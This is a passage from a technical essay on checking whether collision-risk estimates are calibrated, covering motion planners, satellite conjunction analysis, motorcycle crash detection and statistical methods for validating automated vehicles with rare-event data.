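The gap between the two scores widens as collisions become rarer. If the true probability is p and the forecast is q, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term is the same for every forecaster, and for small probabilities it is much larger than the second. The table shows this for a true probability of one in a million.

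| Forecast | Increase in expected Brier score (from about 10⁻⁶) | Increase in expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 in a million | 8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 45% |
| 1 in a million | none | none |
| 0.1 in a million | 8 × 10⁻¹³ | 9% |
| Zero | 10⁻¹² | infinite |

A forecast ten times too high worsens the Brier score by less than one part in 10,000. An estimator that always returns zero is useless but gets an almost perfect score.

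Log loss is more sensitive, but it penalises a tenfold overestimate about five times as heavily as a tenfold underestimate, even though the underestimate is more dangerous. It also becomes infinite if even one collision follows a forecast of zero. Software usually replaces zero with a small number to avoid this, and the score then depends on the number the programmer picked. Both scores still require many cases, including some collisions.

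### A robot in a crowded corridor

Developers of motion planners usually report how often the vehicle crashed or reached its goal, but seldom check the probabilities the planner acted on. Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026), in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*, checked these probabilities for a small wheeled robot in simulation. The robot travelled 36 m along a corridor 6 m wide, at up to 1 m/s, while pedestrians walked along or across the corridor. The study covered three crowd densities, with at least 100 runs per setting.

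Twenty times a second, the planner draws 400 random variations of its current plan, predicts each 2 s ahead and averages them, giving more weight to those with lower cost. The cost includes a collision probability that accounts for uncertainty about where the robot is and where the pedestrians will be. The corridor has no landmarks, so the robot's estimate of its own position is often uncertain.

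With default settings, the robot reached its goal in 78.0% of runs in the densest crowd, compared with 50.4% when it used the planner from *Dynamic Risk-Aware MPPI for Mobile Robots in Crowds* (Trevisan, Mustafa and colleagues, 2025). That planner does not account for uncertainty about the robot's own position.

Serfling and colleagues then made the uncertainties wrong on purpose. For the robot's position, they changed the noise that the localisation software assumes in the robot's movement. For the pedestrians, they changed the initial uncertainty and, in the inflated setting, multiplied the variance by 1.2 at each prediction step. Over 40 steps, that factor alone increases the standard deviation 38-fold. They confirmed the effect by comparing the actual errors with the stated uncertainties. The results for the densest crowd were:

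| Pedestrian uncertainty | Position uncertainty | Goal reached | Mean speed | Predicted risk | Time steps in collision | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too small | Too small | 87.7% | 0.80 m/s | 0.09% | 4.82% | 0.047 | 1.04 |
| Too small | Too large | 47.3% | 0.80 m/s | 0.04% | 5.31% | 0.053 | 1.16 |
| Too large | Too small | 95.4% | 0.72 m/s | 1.59% | 4.06% | 0.035 | 0.13 |
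| Too large | Too large | 67.3% | 0.80 m/s | 0.76% | 4.83% | 0.045 | 0.20 |

Inflating only the pedestrian uncertainty made the robot slow and cautious. But inflating the position uncertainty as well halved the predicted risk. The robot sped up, and its success rate fell from 95.4% to 67.3%. In the sparsest crowd, the same change lowered the success rate by only one percentage point.

The scores show which estimates are worst. In the first row, a forecaster who gave the average collision share at every time step would have a Brier score of 0.046 and a log loss of 0.19. The planner's Brier score is only slightly worse, but its log loss is more than five times as high.

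Predicted risk was lower than the observed collision share in all twelve combinations of crowd and setting, by a factor of about 2 to 130. Serfling and colleagues describe the predicted risk of 1.59% in the third row as overly conservative, but the robot was in collision 4.06% of the time. Inflated uncertainty made the robot drive cautiously, but the predicted risk was still too low.

Some of the shortfall may come from a mismatch in geometry rather than from the altered uncertainties. The simulation counts a collision when the centres of robot and pedestrian are less than 0.8 m apart. As the paper's formulas are written, the planner checks a square that extends 0.4 m from the robot's centre in each direction. A pedestrian 0.6 m straight ahead counts as a collision but lies outside this square, so if both positions are known almost exactly, the planner gives that collision a probability near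 zero.

The test also scores only the prediction for the next 0.05 s, in which the robot moves at most 5 cm, so it mostly measures whether the planner detects a contact that has begun or is about to begin. It does not show how accurate the risk estimates are one or two seconds ahead, when the robot can still avoid someone. The time steps are not independent, because a contact that lasts one second fills 20 of them. There are therefore far fewer separate collisions than scored steps. The averages also leave out runs in which the robot failed to reach its goal.

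The planner's risk threshold is also unclear. One formula allows a collision probability of up to 1 − σ, while another rejects a plan only if the probability exceeds σ. With σ set to 0.95, the limit is 5% by the first formula and 95% by the second. Trevisan and colleagues use σ for the acceptable collision probability, which fits the second formula. A limit of 95% would reject almost no plans, so only the risk term in the cost function would make the robot cautious.

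Serfling and colleagues conclude that planners need accurately calibrated uncertainties. Their finding that extra uncertainty can lower the calculated risk is convincing because it matches the mathematics, but the wider conclusion is less well supported. When both uncertainties were too small, the robot reached its goal more often than with the default settings at every crowd density. Changing the assumed movement noise can also alter the position estimate itself, so some runs may have failed because the robot's position estimate was wrong rather than because its uncertainty was too small.

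### Probability dilution

The drop in predicted risk is an example of probability dilution, in which a less certain position estimate produces a lower collision probability. Suppose a sensor estimates that a pedestrian is 3 m to the side of a vehicle's path, with a normally distributed error, and a collision happens if she is within 1 m of the path.

| Standard deviation | Collision probability | Chance of measuring 3 m or more if she is really at 1 m |
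|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 3 m | 16% | 34% |
| 10 m | 7.6% | 77% |

As the spread grows from 1 to 3 m, more of the distribution reaches the collision zone. Beyond 3 m, the distribution is so wide that a shrinking share of it lies in any 2 m strip. A car whose camera is getting dirtier could therefore calculate that its risk is falling and speed up.

Dilution became controversial among satellite operators, who must decide days in advance whether to move a satellite out of another object's way. In *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) point out that tracking errors are often hundreds of metres, while satellites are only a few metres across. If the error is ten times the combined radius of the two objects, the calculated collision probability can never exceed 0.5%, even if they are heading straight for each other.

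Satellite operators compensate by acting at low collision probabilities. NASA requires action when the estimated probability exceeds one in 10,000. Balch and colleagues calculated how well an earlier NASA threshold of 4.4 in 10,000 would detect head-on collisions. It detects 91.2% of them when the tracking error is ten times the combined radius of the two objects, 64.8% at 20 times, and none above about 34 times. If the combined radius is 5 m, the threshold detects no collisions once the error exceeds about 170 m. No single threshold therefore gives the same detection rate at every level of tracking error.

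An operator who dismisses predictions with a collision probability below one in 10,000 can miss far more than one collision in 10,000. In *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction*, Carpenter, Davison and colleagues (2025) simulated 10,000 predictions for two objects on an exact collision course, with an error of 100 m and a combined radius of 10 m. The calculated probability fell below the threshold in 2% of them, so the operator would have dismissed the collision 200 times as often as the threshold might seem to imply.

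Whether these low probabilities are wrong depends on what the spread represents. If a thruster pushes a satellite in a random direction, a stronger push does make a collision less likely. Worse tracking data widen the spread without moving the satellite. Balch and colleagues conclude that assigning probabilities to a fixed but unknown position is unsafe in general. Their false confidence theorem states that any such method will almost always assign a high probability to some false statement. They prove it by drawing a region around the true value so small that the method must assign nearly all its probability to the false statement that the value lies outside.

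*the false confidence theorem and bayesian reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this is not a paradox. Before someone shoots at a target, it is correct to say that the bullet will almost certainly miss any given tiny circle, including the one later drawn around the hole. Similarly, two satellites about which nothing is known probably will not collide, since most pairs don't.

Both sides are right, one about calibration and the other about discrimination. If the assumed spread is correct and objects pass each other at all distances equally often, the diluted probabilities are calibrated, so about 0.5% of the encounters rated at 0.5% end in a collision. But when every encounter is rated at 0.5% or less, the estimate hardly separates collisions from misses, and an operator who acts only above 1% will not prevent any collisions. A reliability diagram would not show this problem.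 In the corridor experiment, the spreads were also wrong, which made calibration worse.

An alternative is to calculate the probability of a measurement at least as large as the one observed if a collision were coming. The last column of the table gives this probability for a pedestrian at the edge of the collision zone, and it rises steadily as the data get worse. With an error of 10 m, a measurement of 3 m or more would be quite normal, so it gives no reason to rule out a collision.

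*Confidence in confidence distributions!* (Cunen, Hjort and Schweder, 2020) applies the same idea to satellites. In one example, with a combined radius of 2, an error of 2.5 and a measured distance of 5, the standard calculation gives a collision probability of about 5%, while the paper's method gives 22% confidence that the satellites will collide. In simulations of satellites that only just collide, the paper's method wrongly reported more than 95% confidence in safety in 5% of cases, whatever the error. The standard method did so more often as the error grew. However, this confidence value is not the frequency of collisions among similar encounters, so a planner cannot multiply it by severity to get expected harm.

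Such methods also produce many more alarms. In *Satellite Conjunction Assessment Risk Analysis for “Dilution Region” Events*, Hejduk, Snow and Newman tested two alternatives to the ordinary threshold on about 11,000 past encounters of twelve NASA spacecraft. Two days before closest approach, the ordinary threshold called for 48 manoeuvres among the encounters with diluted probabilities. The number was 95 when they used the highest probability that any smaller spread would give, and 364 when they required the 95% error region to stay clear of the satellite.

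Hejduk and colleagues agree that a low diluted probability is no evidence of safety, but they recommend treating it like any other probability, because manoeuvres carry their own risks and about 95% of the debris large enough to destroy a spacecraft is too small to track anyway. This argument is weaker for a car, since slowing down when the camera is dirty has little downside and most of the danger comes from road users whom a clean camera would have detected. Using the highest probability over smaller spreads would raise the pedestrian's estimated risk from 7.6% to 16% when the error is 10 m. This assumes that better data would leave her estimated position at 3 m, and Hejduk and colleagues note that for satellites the estimated position usually changes.

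### Collisions with a predicted risk of zero

Long-term simulations of space debris contain enough collisions to test calibration at very low probabilities. The standard "cube" method divides space into cells and, to save computing time, calculates a collision probability only for objects in the same cell. It therefore assigns zero probability to a collision between two objects on either side of a cell boundary, however close they are.

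Medhin and Servadio (2026), in *Beyond the Cube*, tested a version that adds a second grid, shifted by half a cell. They sent 200 simulated objects through a volume 100 km across, with cells 50 km wide, and repeated this thousands of times. Because probabilities this small differ by factors rather than by percentage points, they drew the reliability diagram on logarithmic scales and fitted a straight line:

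log₁₀ P̄ = m · log₁₀ f + log₁₀ A

where P̄ is the average prediction in a bin and f the observed frequency. A calibrated method has m = 1 and A = 1. If m is greater than 1, predictions rise too steeply, so any overestimate grows with the risk. The fourth column below applies the fitted lines to an observed frequency of 10 in a million, which lies within the range of the predictions.

| Method | Slope m | Intercept A | Prediction where 10 in a million collide | Collisions given zero risk |
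|---|---|---|---|---|
| One grid | 1.13 | 4.84 | 10.7 in a million | 7.09% |
| Two grids | 1.10 | 4.63 | 14.7 in a million | 0.55% |
| Two grids, corrected for distance | 0.98 | 0.98 | 12.2 in a million | 0.55% |

The correction lowers the probability for pairs separated by more than the average distance between two random points in a cell. Medhin and Servadio derived it from the geometry of the cell without fitting it to any collisions, so the improvement does not come from tuning to the test data.

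The slope and intercept can still be misleading. The intercept is the line's value at a frequency of 100%, thousands of times higher than any frequency in the data, and Medhin and Servadio warn that it is sensitive to small changes in slope. The corrected method has the best slope and intercept, but at 10 in a million it overestimates by 22%, compared with 7% for the single grid.

The single grid also has the lowest expected calibration error, although it assigned zero risk to 7.09% of the collisions. These cases cannot appear on the line because zero has no logarithm, so any log-scale diagram should come with a count of collisions whose predicted risk was zero. For cars, this count would reveal motion predictors that save time by leaving out unlikely movements.

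### A calibration curve for motorcycle crashes

Shevtekar, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *MotoSafety*, report both discrimination and calibration for a neural network that detects motorcycle collisions. In a riding simulator, 51 men each rode a 4.8 km urban route three times, under different levels of time pressure. The researchers cut the recordings into 129,209 overlapping windows of 0.96 s and tested the network on riders whose data it had not seen in training. It reached an AUC of 0.993, and its calibration curve shows predicted probabilities close to the observed frequencies. The researchers give the curve only as a figure and report no calibration error, Brier score or log loss.

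The network estimates whether a collision occurs within the window it is given, and some windows show the impact itself or the motorcycle sliding afterwards. Shevtekar and colleagues acknowledge that the network does not forecast collisions and leave that to later work. The high AUC therefore partly reflects how different a crash looks from normal riding.

Collisions also account for 21% of the windows, far more than in real traffic. A new window starts every 0.48 s, or 7,500 an hour, so even a 1% false-alarm rate would give the rider 75 false alarms an hour. Shevtekar and colleagues nevertheless take the high AUC as a sign that false alarms would be rare.

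The training method is another reason to check calibration numerically. The network minimises focal loss, which gives less weight to cases the network already classifies well. Unlike log loss, focal loss is not a proper scoring rule, so with the setting used here, a model gets the best expected score for an event with a true probability of 1% by predicting about 15%. Overfitting tends to push predicted probabilities the other way, towards 0% or 100%, so the two effects may partly cancel, but this isn't guaranteed.

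### Recalibration

Engineers can repair a miscalibrated estimator by passing its output through a correction learned from past outcomes. Logistic recalibration, also called Platt scaling, fits two numbers a and b in

ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a + b · ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the original estimate and p′ the corrected one. Isotonic regression instead fits any curve of steps that never falls, which is more flexible but needs more data.

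Both methods need recorded outcomes that were not used to build the estimator, including enough collisions to fit the curve. They also assume that the relation between estimate and outcome will stay the same in use. If only the share of collisions changes, the estimate can be corrected by multiplying its odds by the ratio of the new overall odds of a collision to the old. For example, the motorcycle network might estimate a 50% risk when calibrated for data with 21% collisions. If only one window in a million contains a collision on the road, the corrected risk is about 4 in a million. This correction assumes that crashes and normal riding each look the same on the road as in the simulator.

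Recalibration leaves the ranking of cases unchanged, apart from ties, so it cannot improve poor discrimination. It also cannot undo dilution. In the pedestrian example, errors of 1.4 m and 10 m both give a collision probability of 7.6%, so a correction based only on that probability must treat the two cases alike. To distinguish them, engineers would have to include the spread as a second input.

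An estimator that is right on average can still underestimate the risk of the plans that are carried out, because the planner favours plans with low estimates. Suppose ten plans each have a true risk of 1%, and the estimator gives each plan 0.5% or 1.5% at random. The planner picks the plan with the lowest estimate, which is almost always 0.5%. Engineers therefore have to compare predictions with outcomes for the plans that the vehicle carried out, and check again after recalibrating the estimator, because new estimates lead to different choices.

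### Conformal prediction

Serfling and colleagues suggest conformal prediction as a way to adjust uncertainties during operation, though they have not tried it. The method corrects the predicted positions rather than the collision probability. In its basic form, it works as follows:

1. Collect n past predictions and measure how far each was from the actual position.
2. Sort these errors and take the one at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the accepted share of misses.
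3. Draw a circle with this radius around each new prediction.

With 999 past errors and α = 1%, the radius is the 990th smallest error. The next pedestrian will then be inside the circle with a probability of at least 99%, however poor the predictor is, because larger errors produce a larger circle. If the vehicle stays clear of the circle, the probability of hitting the pedestrian at that moment is at most 1%.

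The guarantee requires the old and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Successive images of the same pedestrian break this assumption because their errors are similar. One remedy is to count each encounter once, using its largest error. A new city or season also breaks exchangeability. The planner can break it too, if people react differently once the vehicle keeps a larger distance. Adaptive versions enlarge the circle after a miss and shrink it otherwise. They do not need exchangeability, but they control only the average share of misses over a long period.

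Even when the assumption holds, the 99% is an average over all situations. If 9% of encounters happen in rain, the circle could contain the pedestrian 99.9% of the time in dry weather but only 90% of the time in rain. Engineers can set a separate radius for rain if they have enough rainy data. Very small risks are impractical to guarantee, because setting α to one in a million requires at least 999,999 past encounters.

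### Why agreement with perceived risk is not calibration

Some researchers compare risk estimates with how dangerous a situation feels to people. He, Happee and Wang (2023), in *A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles*, model the risk that drivers feel while an automated system steers and brakes under their supervision. Their model calculates how much the car would have to change its velocity to avoid a possible collision, and gives more weight to higher speeds. In their tests, it generally matched drivers' ratings better than three other models did.

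He and colleagues note that perceived risk can differ from actual risk. One of the models they compare is a regression that predicts a perceived-risk rating from 0 to 10 when a vehicle merges in front of the car and brakes. Halving the smallest gap raises the rating by 1.7 points, and the actual danger plausibly rises too. But the rating is also 0.8 points lower for someone who has held a licence for 20 years longer, and 0.5 points higher for women than for men. Because the automated car is driving, neither factor can change the chance of a crash in the same manoeuvre.

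A rating of 5 also cannot be compared with an observed frequency. He and colleagues use "calibrate" to mean adjusting a model's parameters to fit the ratings. A close fit is useful for designing a car that people trust and do not override needlessly. But people can feel safe beside a van that hides a pedestrian, and a model that fits their ratings perfectly will reproduce that mistake.

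## Getting evidence when crashes are too rare to count

Comparing predicted with observed risk requires collisions, and a car fit for public roads has hardly any. If an event does not occur in n independent trials, engineers can say with 95% confidence that its probability is at most about 3/n, because an event with that probability would be absent from all n trials only about 5% of the time.

For driving time or distance, the same reasoning gives

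T = −ln(α) / A

where A is the highest acceptable rate, α is the accepted chance that a system at exactly that rate passes, and T is the event-free driving required. With α at 5%, T is 3/A. Supporting a rate of one serious collision per ten million hours therefore takes 30 million hours without one. A hundred cars driving day and night would need 34 years.

Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, trace this formula to ISO 21448 and examine ways of shortening the test. The standard's example uses only 67% confidence, which would cut the 30 million hours to 11 million. Requiring 99% confidence would raise the total to 46 million hours.

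A safe car can easily fail such a test. A car with half the permitted collision rate has only a 22% chance of completing 30 million hours without a collision. If a collision happens, the engineers can't just extend the test, because that would give an unsafe car a second chance to pass by luck. They have to start again, unless they planned from the outset to allow one collision in 47 million hours.

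Other statistical methods save less driving than they seem to. Sequential testing lets engineers check the result as they go. But for a 1% chance of passing an unsafe system, Betschinske and colleagues show that it can require less driving than the fixed test's minimum distance only if engineers accept a chance of about 92% or more that a sufficiently safe system will fail. Bayesian methods start from a prior, an assumption about which rates are plausible. The commonly used Jeffreys prior shortens the 30 million hours to 19 million, but the saving comes entirely from assuming that low rates are more likely.

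### Checking each risk level

A low collision rate for the whole fleet does not show that a runtime estimate is right at each level of risk. To check each level, engineers have to count collisions. A test that requires zero collisions is unsuitable, because a correct estimate of one collision per ten million hours implies about three in 30 million hours. With ten collisions at a given level, the 95% confidence interval runs from about half the observed rate to almost twice that rate.

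| Estimated collision rate | Share of driving | Hours at this level for ten collisions | Total driving needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 10 million hours | 80% | 100 million | 125 million hours |
| 1 per million hours | 19% | 10 million | 53 million hours |
| 1 per 100,000 hours | 1% | 1 million | 100 million hours |

The highest level needs almost as much total driving as the lowest because the car is rarely at that level. If heavy rain makes up 2% of the hours at the lowest level, checking that level in heavy rain alone takes more than six billion hours of driving. A software update that changes how the car drives may make the earlier hours unrepresentative.

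### Splitting a rare event into more frequent ones

Sometimes engineers can measure the steps that lead to a collision. Suppose a pedestrian steps out in front of the car at most once in 10,000 hours, and the limit is one collision in ten million hours. The car meets the limit if it hits at most one in 1,000 of these pedestrians. About 3,700 encounters without a collision would show this with 97.5% confidence. If the engineers also know the frequency of encounters with 97.5% confidence, they can conclude with at least 95% confidence that the car meets the limit.

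The engineers could stage those encounters on a test track, but the staged pedestrians have to dress and move like the real ones, in similar lighting. The frequency may also depend on how the car drives. And the calculation covers only collisions that begin in the way the engineers foresaw.

### Near misses and other surrogate measures

Near misses are common enough to count. Engineers usually define them by a surrogate measure, such as a time to collision below 1.5 s. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) describes such measures as reliable for ranking encounters but unreliable for estimating absolute risk. Many encounters below 1.5 s end safely, and researchers disagree about which values between 1.0 and 2.5 s are dangerous. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration*, also object that time to collision accounts only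 for a gap closing along one line, although drivers avoid crashes by steering as well as braking.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, tested several measures on recorded crashes and near-crashes. They took 180 dangerous and 129 safe sequences from the 100-Car study, which recorded 100 cars over about two million miles. Because humans drove these cars, no monitor changed the outcomes by braking. Li and colleagues also trained a neural network of their own on three kinds of comparison:

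- A moment close to the impact is riskier than an earlier one.
- A moment from a dangerous sequence is riskier than one from a safe sequence.
- A scene becomes riskier if the gap shrinks or the closing speed rises.

They then applied the measures to crashes from SHRP2, a larger American study whose data had not been used to train the network. In the table, precision is the share of warnings that were justified when the threshold was low enough to catch at least 90% of dangerous sequences. The warning time is the longest average achievable with at least 90% precision.

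| Measure | Precision, 100-Car | Warning time, 100-Car | Precision, SHRP2 | Warning time, SHRP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision in two dimensions | 65.4% | 3.3 s | 0% | 1.8 s |
| Time advantage (margin at a shared crossing point) | 98.1% | 2.9 s | 75.6% | 0.8 s |
| Emergency index (evasive effort needed) | 97.3% | 3.5 s | 70.2% | 2.1 s |
| GSSM (how unusually small the gap is) | 97.2% | 3.5 s | 93.7% | 2.6 s |
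| Li and colleagues' network | 99.4% | 4.3 s | 93.7% | 6.0 s |

The three measures based on simple motion formulas did much worse on the second dataset. The zero for time to collision suggests no threshold caught 90% of the crashes. GSSM, the generalized surrogate safety measure, held up better. It learns from ordinary traffic which gaps are normal in a given situation, without crash data. In *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale*, a basic version gave a median of 2.6 s to prevent a collision across 2,591 crashes and near-crashes. The new network warned much earlier on SHRP2, but its warnings were no more precise than GSSM's.

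These precision figures would not hold in ordinary traffic. In the 100-Car data, 58% of the sequences are dangerous, and 99.4% precision means about one false alarm among the 129 safe ones. If only one sequence in 10,000 were dangerous, the same false-alarm rate would make about 99% of warnings false. Li and colleagues also left out safe sequences with braking harder than 1.5 m/s², which probably removed many of the harmless scenes most likely to trigger an alarm. The warning times allow an even looser threshold, at which up to 20 of the 129 safe sequences could trigger false alarms.

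The test is good evidence that learned measures can transfer from one set of recordings to another. It doesn't measure calibration, because the network's score only ranks moments by danger.

### Extrapolating from near misses to crashes

Extreme value theory turns near misses into a crash rate. Hydrologists use the same mathematics to estimate the height of a flood that nobody has yet seen. For driving, the method has four steps:

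1. Choose a measure that reaches a known value when a crash becomes unavoidable.
2. Record its worst value in each stretch of driving, and keep the values above a high threshold.
3. Fit a standard curve, the generalized Pareto distribution, to those values.
4. Extend the curve to the crash value and read off the probability.

The curve is

P(X > x) = ζ · [1 + ξ(x − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ)

where

- x is a value of the measure above the threshold u;
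- ζ is the share of stretches that exceed the threshold;
- σ sets the scale of the excesses;
- ξ is the shape, which determines how quickly the tail thins out.

In *Microscopic and Macroscopic Risk Metrics for the Safety Validation of Automated Driving*, Junietz (2019) applied the method to drone recordings of about 110,000 vehicles, each crossing a 420 m stretch of German motorway. To calculate his risk index, he searched for the least demanding path over the next 2 s and rated the acceleration, reaction time and precision it required. An index of 100 means that the crash is unavoidable.

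The vehicles covered about 45,000 km without a crash. By the 3/n rule, that supports a lower bound of 15,000 km on the average distance between crashes. The extrapolation raised this bound about 15-fold. The average distance between crashes on German motorways is about 8 million km, which is compatible with the bound but hardly tests it. The crash rate on the recorded sections, which were straight and had no junctions or roadworks, is unknown.

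The highest index in the data was 38, so most of the curve between there and 100 is extrapolation. With Junietz's threshold of 12.5 and his estimated σ of 5.5, the shape has an enormous effect:

| Shape ξ | Chance that a value above 12.5 reaches 100 |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | zero |
| 0 | 1 in 8 million |
| 0.1 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 1,300 |

Junietz's 95% confidence interval for ξ was his estimate plus or minus about 0.35, so the data are consistent with all four rows. He therefore uses the lower bound instead of the best estimate.

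The bound also depends on how engineers define the measure. When Junietz changed the formula for reaction time, the number of vehicles with an index above 10 fell from 103 to 37, and the lower bound rose above the German average. This result does not fit his conclusion that the bound stays between 100,000 and 1 million km whatever the parameters.

Other applications look more promising. Betschinske and colleagues describe work in which Åsljung and co-workers extrapolated collision rates that agreed with traffic statistics. The method needed much less driving than a crash-free test, though its accuracy depended heavily on the measure used. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) reports that Anis and colleagues have since estimated short-term crash risk on six city road networks in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, using near misses that automated vehicles' sensors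 had recorded.

The method assumes that crashes are the extreme end of the same process that produces near misses. This is plausible for tailgating, where ever smaller gaps lead to a collision. But an automated car may keep generous gaps for a million hours and then hit a pedestrian it never detected. Its earlier driving would contain no tail of near misses from which to predict that crash. If the near-miss data also come from the car's own perception, they will omit any pedestrian it narrowly missed without detecting.

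### Making rare events frequent in simulation

A simulator can produce dangerous encounters on demand, but their share in the simulation then no longer matches their share on the road. Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting. If f is the real distribution of situations and g the one that the engineers sample from, the estimated collision probability is

P = (1/N) Σ R(xᵢ) · f(xᵢ) / g(xᵢ)

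where N is the number of runs, xᵢ is the situation in run i, and R is 1 if the run ends in a collision and 0 otherwise.

Suppose one pedestrian in 1,000 steps out very close to the car, and the car hits 20% of those but none of the others. The true collision probability is 0.0002. In 10,000 ordinary runs, the engineers can expect two collisions, and their estimate has a typical error of 71%. Suppose they instead make the pedestrian step out very close in half of the runs, and give each of those runs a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. About 1,000 of the 10,000 runs then end in a collision, and the estimate is 1,000 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 0.0002, with a typical error of 3%. Ordinary sampling would need more than five million runs for the same accuracy.

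A small statistical error does not prove that the sampling covered every important danger, because there may be one that the engineers did not expect. Suppose the car also hits one in 10,000 of the pedestrians who step out farther away, because low sun blinds the camera. The true probability is then 0.0003. Only 5,000 runs cover these pedestrians, and there is a 61% chance that none of those runs ends in a collision. In that case, the engineers get 0.0002 again, with the same apparent error of 3%.

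The same idea could in principle shorten road tests, by sending cars along difficult routes and weighting the results. Betschinske and colleagues found no study that quantified how much shorter the tests would be. Nobody has yet shown how to calculate the weights, because a route involves so many features.

### From measured exposure to injuries per hour

de Gelder, Elrofai and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Quantification for Automated Driving Systems in Real-World Driving Scenarios*, combine weighted simulation with measured exposure:

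1. Identify the types of scenario the system will meet.
2. Count in recorded traffic how often each type occurs per hour.
3. Fit a distribution to the recorded speeds, gaps and decelerations, and simulate the system in scenarios drawn from it.
4. Calculate the collision probability, sampling dangerous versions more often.
5. Apply an injury curve to the impact speeds.
6. Multiply exposure by injury probability.

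The researchers tried it on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a distance from the car ahead. Twenty people drove a 50 km route six times each, giving 63 hours of recordings. For each scenario type, the researchers ran 10,000 ordinary simulations and used the 200 with the shortest times to collision to decide where to sample more densely. The table gives the average time between crashes with at least a moderate injury, with the cruise control alone and with a driver who takes over when necessary.

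| Scenario | Occurrences per hour | System alone | With a driver as backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car ahead brakes | 20.6 | 4,300 hours | 175,000 hours |
| Another car cuts in | 4.7 | 57,000 hours | 57,000 hours |
| Approaching a slower car | 4.6 | 10,000 hours | 1.3 billion hours |

The ratio between the two results measures controllability. A driver hardly helps when another car cuts in, because there is too little time. But a driver prevents nearly every injury when the driver's car approaches a slower one. The results also show which faults matter. For example, limiting braking to 3 m/s² makes the injury rate about 50 times as high when the car ahead brakes.

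The figure of 1.3 billion hours depends on the driver model, in which the driver always reacts, after 0.92 s on average. If one driver in 1,000 did not react, injuries would occur about once in ten million hours, more than 100 times as often. Even without that change, de Gelder and colleagues put the sampling error for this scenario at almost 100% of the estimate.

The sampling error does not include errors in the traffic data. The recordings contain only 297 cut-ins, yet the method estimates injury probabilities of a few in a million per cut-in. Estimates this small depend on how the fitted distribution extends beyond the recorded cases, an extrapolation much like that of extreme value theory. All the recordings come from one route, in daylight and good weather. The scenarios also occurred more unevenly than a constant rate would produce, so the exposure figures may not apply to other roads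 or times.

De Gelder and colleagues suggest a published list of 67 scenario types as a starting point for a full assessment, and expect that a complex environment will require more. The calculated risk excludes any scenario type missing from the list.

### What an uncertain simulator can establish

A simulated collision rate is only as well supported as the models behind it. If engineers test a car's perception on recordings of 30,000 pedestrians and it detects every one in time, it could still miss one pedestrian in 10,000. If a pedestrian steps out once every 10,000 hours and the car hits everyone it misses, the engineers cannot use this evidence to support a collision rate below one in 100 million hours, even if they simulate a billion encounters with perfect perception.

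The engineers can instead run the simulation with the highest miss rate consistent with the recordings, and with several models of how drivers and pedestrians behave. If the car meets its risk limit in every combination, the conclusion doesn't depend on any single model being right. If it meets the limit only when the simulated drivers are attentive, the engineers know to measure how attentive real drivers are.

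Comparisons between simulated designs are often more reliable than absolute rates, because an error that affects both designs equally cancels out. The finding that weak brakes multiply the injury rate by about 50 would still hold if the simulation were wrong about how often cars ahead brake, but not if it were wrong about how the driver copes with weak brakes. When a simulation produces a collision, engineers can also stage the same encounter on a test track to find out whether the real car fails too.

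Track tests and replayed recordings can check parts of a simulator. Track tests reproduce rare encounters with real cars and sensors, but in surroundings much simpler than a street. Replaying recorded sensor data works for testing new software, but not a new camera or mounting position, because either would have changed the recording. Simulating only selected speeds and distances also assumes, sometimes wrongly, that nothing unusual happens between the chosen values. Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten ways to reduce road testing and concluded that none could replace it completely.

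To measure the gap between simulated and real traffic, Li and colleagues trained their network on simulated encounters alone and tested it on the 100-Car recordings. On a scale where random ranking scores 0.05 and perfect ranking scores 1, it scored about 0.20, compared with 0.97 after training on real events. Adding simulated encounters to a small set of real ones raised the score from 0.71 to about 0.84. With plenty of real data, the simulated encounters made almost no difference.

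### Testing an estimator against its own assumptions

An estimator and a simulator will agree if they make the same mistake. Suppose both assume that 10% of drivers fail to yield, and the estimator predicts two collisions per million merges. The simulation will also give two, but if 20% of real drivers fail to yield, there will be about four on real roads. The simulation is a useful check on the estimator's calculations, but it doesn't test the assumption about drivers.

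The same problem arises with labels. Patel's classifier scored over 99% because the labels came from simple thresholds on its own inputs. *PRISMA* (2023), a method for deriving crash probabilities from recorded traffic, checks its results in example scenarios and against expected trends (risk should rise with closing speed, for example). Such a check can expose a faulty formula, but it can't reveal that every probability is too high.

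Engineers can avoid much of this circularity by keeping the sources of evidence separate. They can simulate road users with a different behaviour model from the predictor's, and fit it to recordings from other places. They can base the simulated perception errors on comparisons with a separate reference sensor, so that the simulation includes objects the car failed to detect. They should not choose test scenarios by the estimator's risk score alone, because the estimator will give low scores to the dangers it overlooks.

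Recorded crashes from another dataset, such as SHRP2 in Li and colleagues' study, are a stronger test than any simulation because their outcomes do not depend on the estimator's assumptions. Splitting one dataset at random is not enough, because neighbouring moments from the same crash would end up in both halves and the estimator could do well by recognising the crash. Engineers need to keep each encounter within one half, and preferably to hold back entire drivers, towns or seasons.

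## Testing controllability estimates and the interventions they trigger

Engineers can test a controllability estimate more directly than a crash risk because they can provoke the hazard. On a test track or in simulation, they can send a dummy into the car's path as often as they like and compare how well the car avoids it with the prediction. Every run yields a measurement, whereas a car may drive for thousands of hours on public roads without a crash. The trials do not measure how often hazards occur, so engineers have to establish that separately.

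### A provocation trial step by step

1. Choose a speed, a surface and a fault, for example 50 km/h on a wet road with one of the two brake circuits disabled.
2. Let the car drive normally for a while, so that it forms its estimate from the evidence it would have on the road.
3. Record the predicted stopping distance, or the predicted impact speed if the car cannot stop in time, just before the event.
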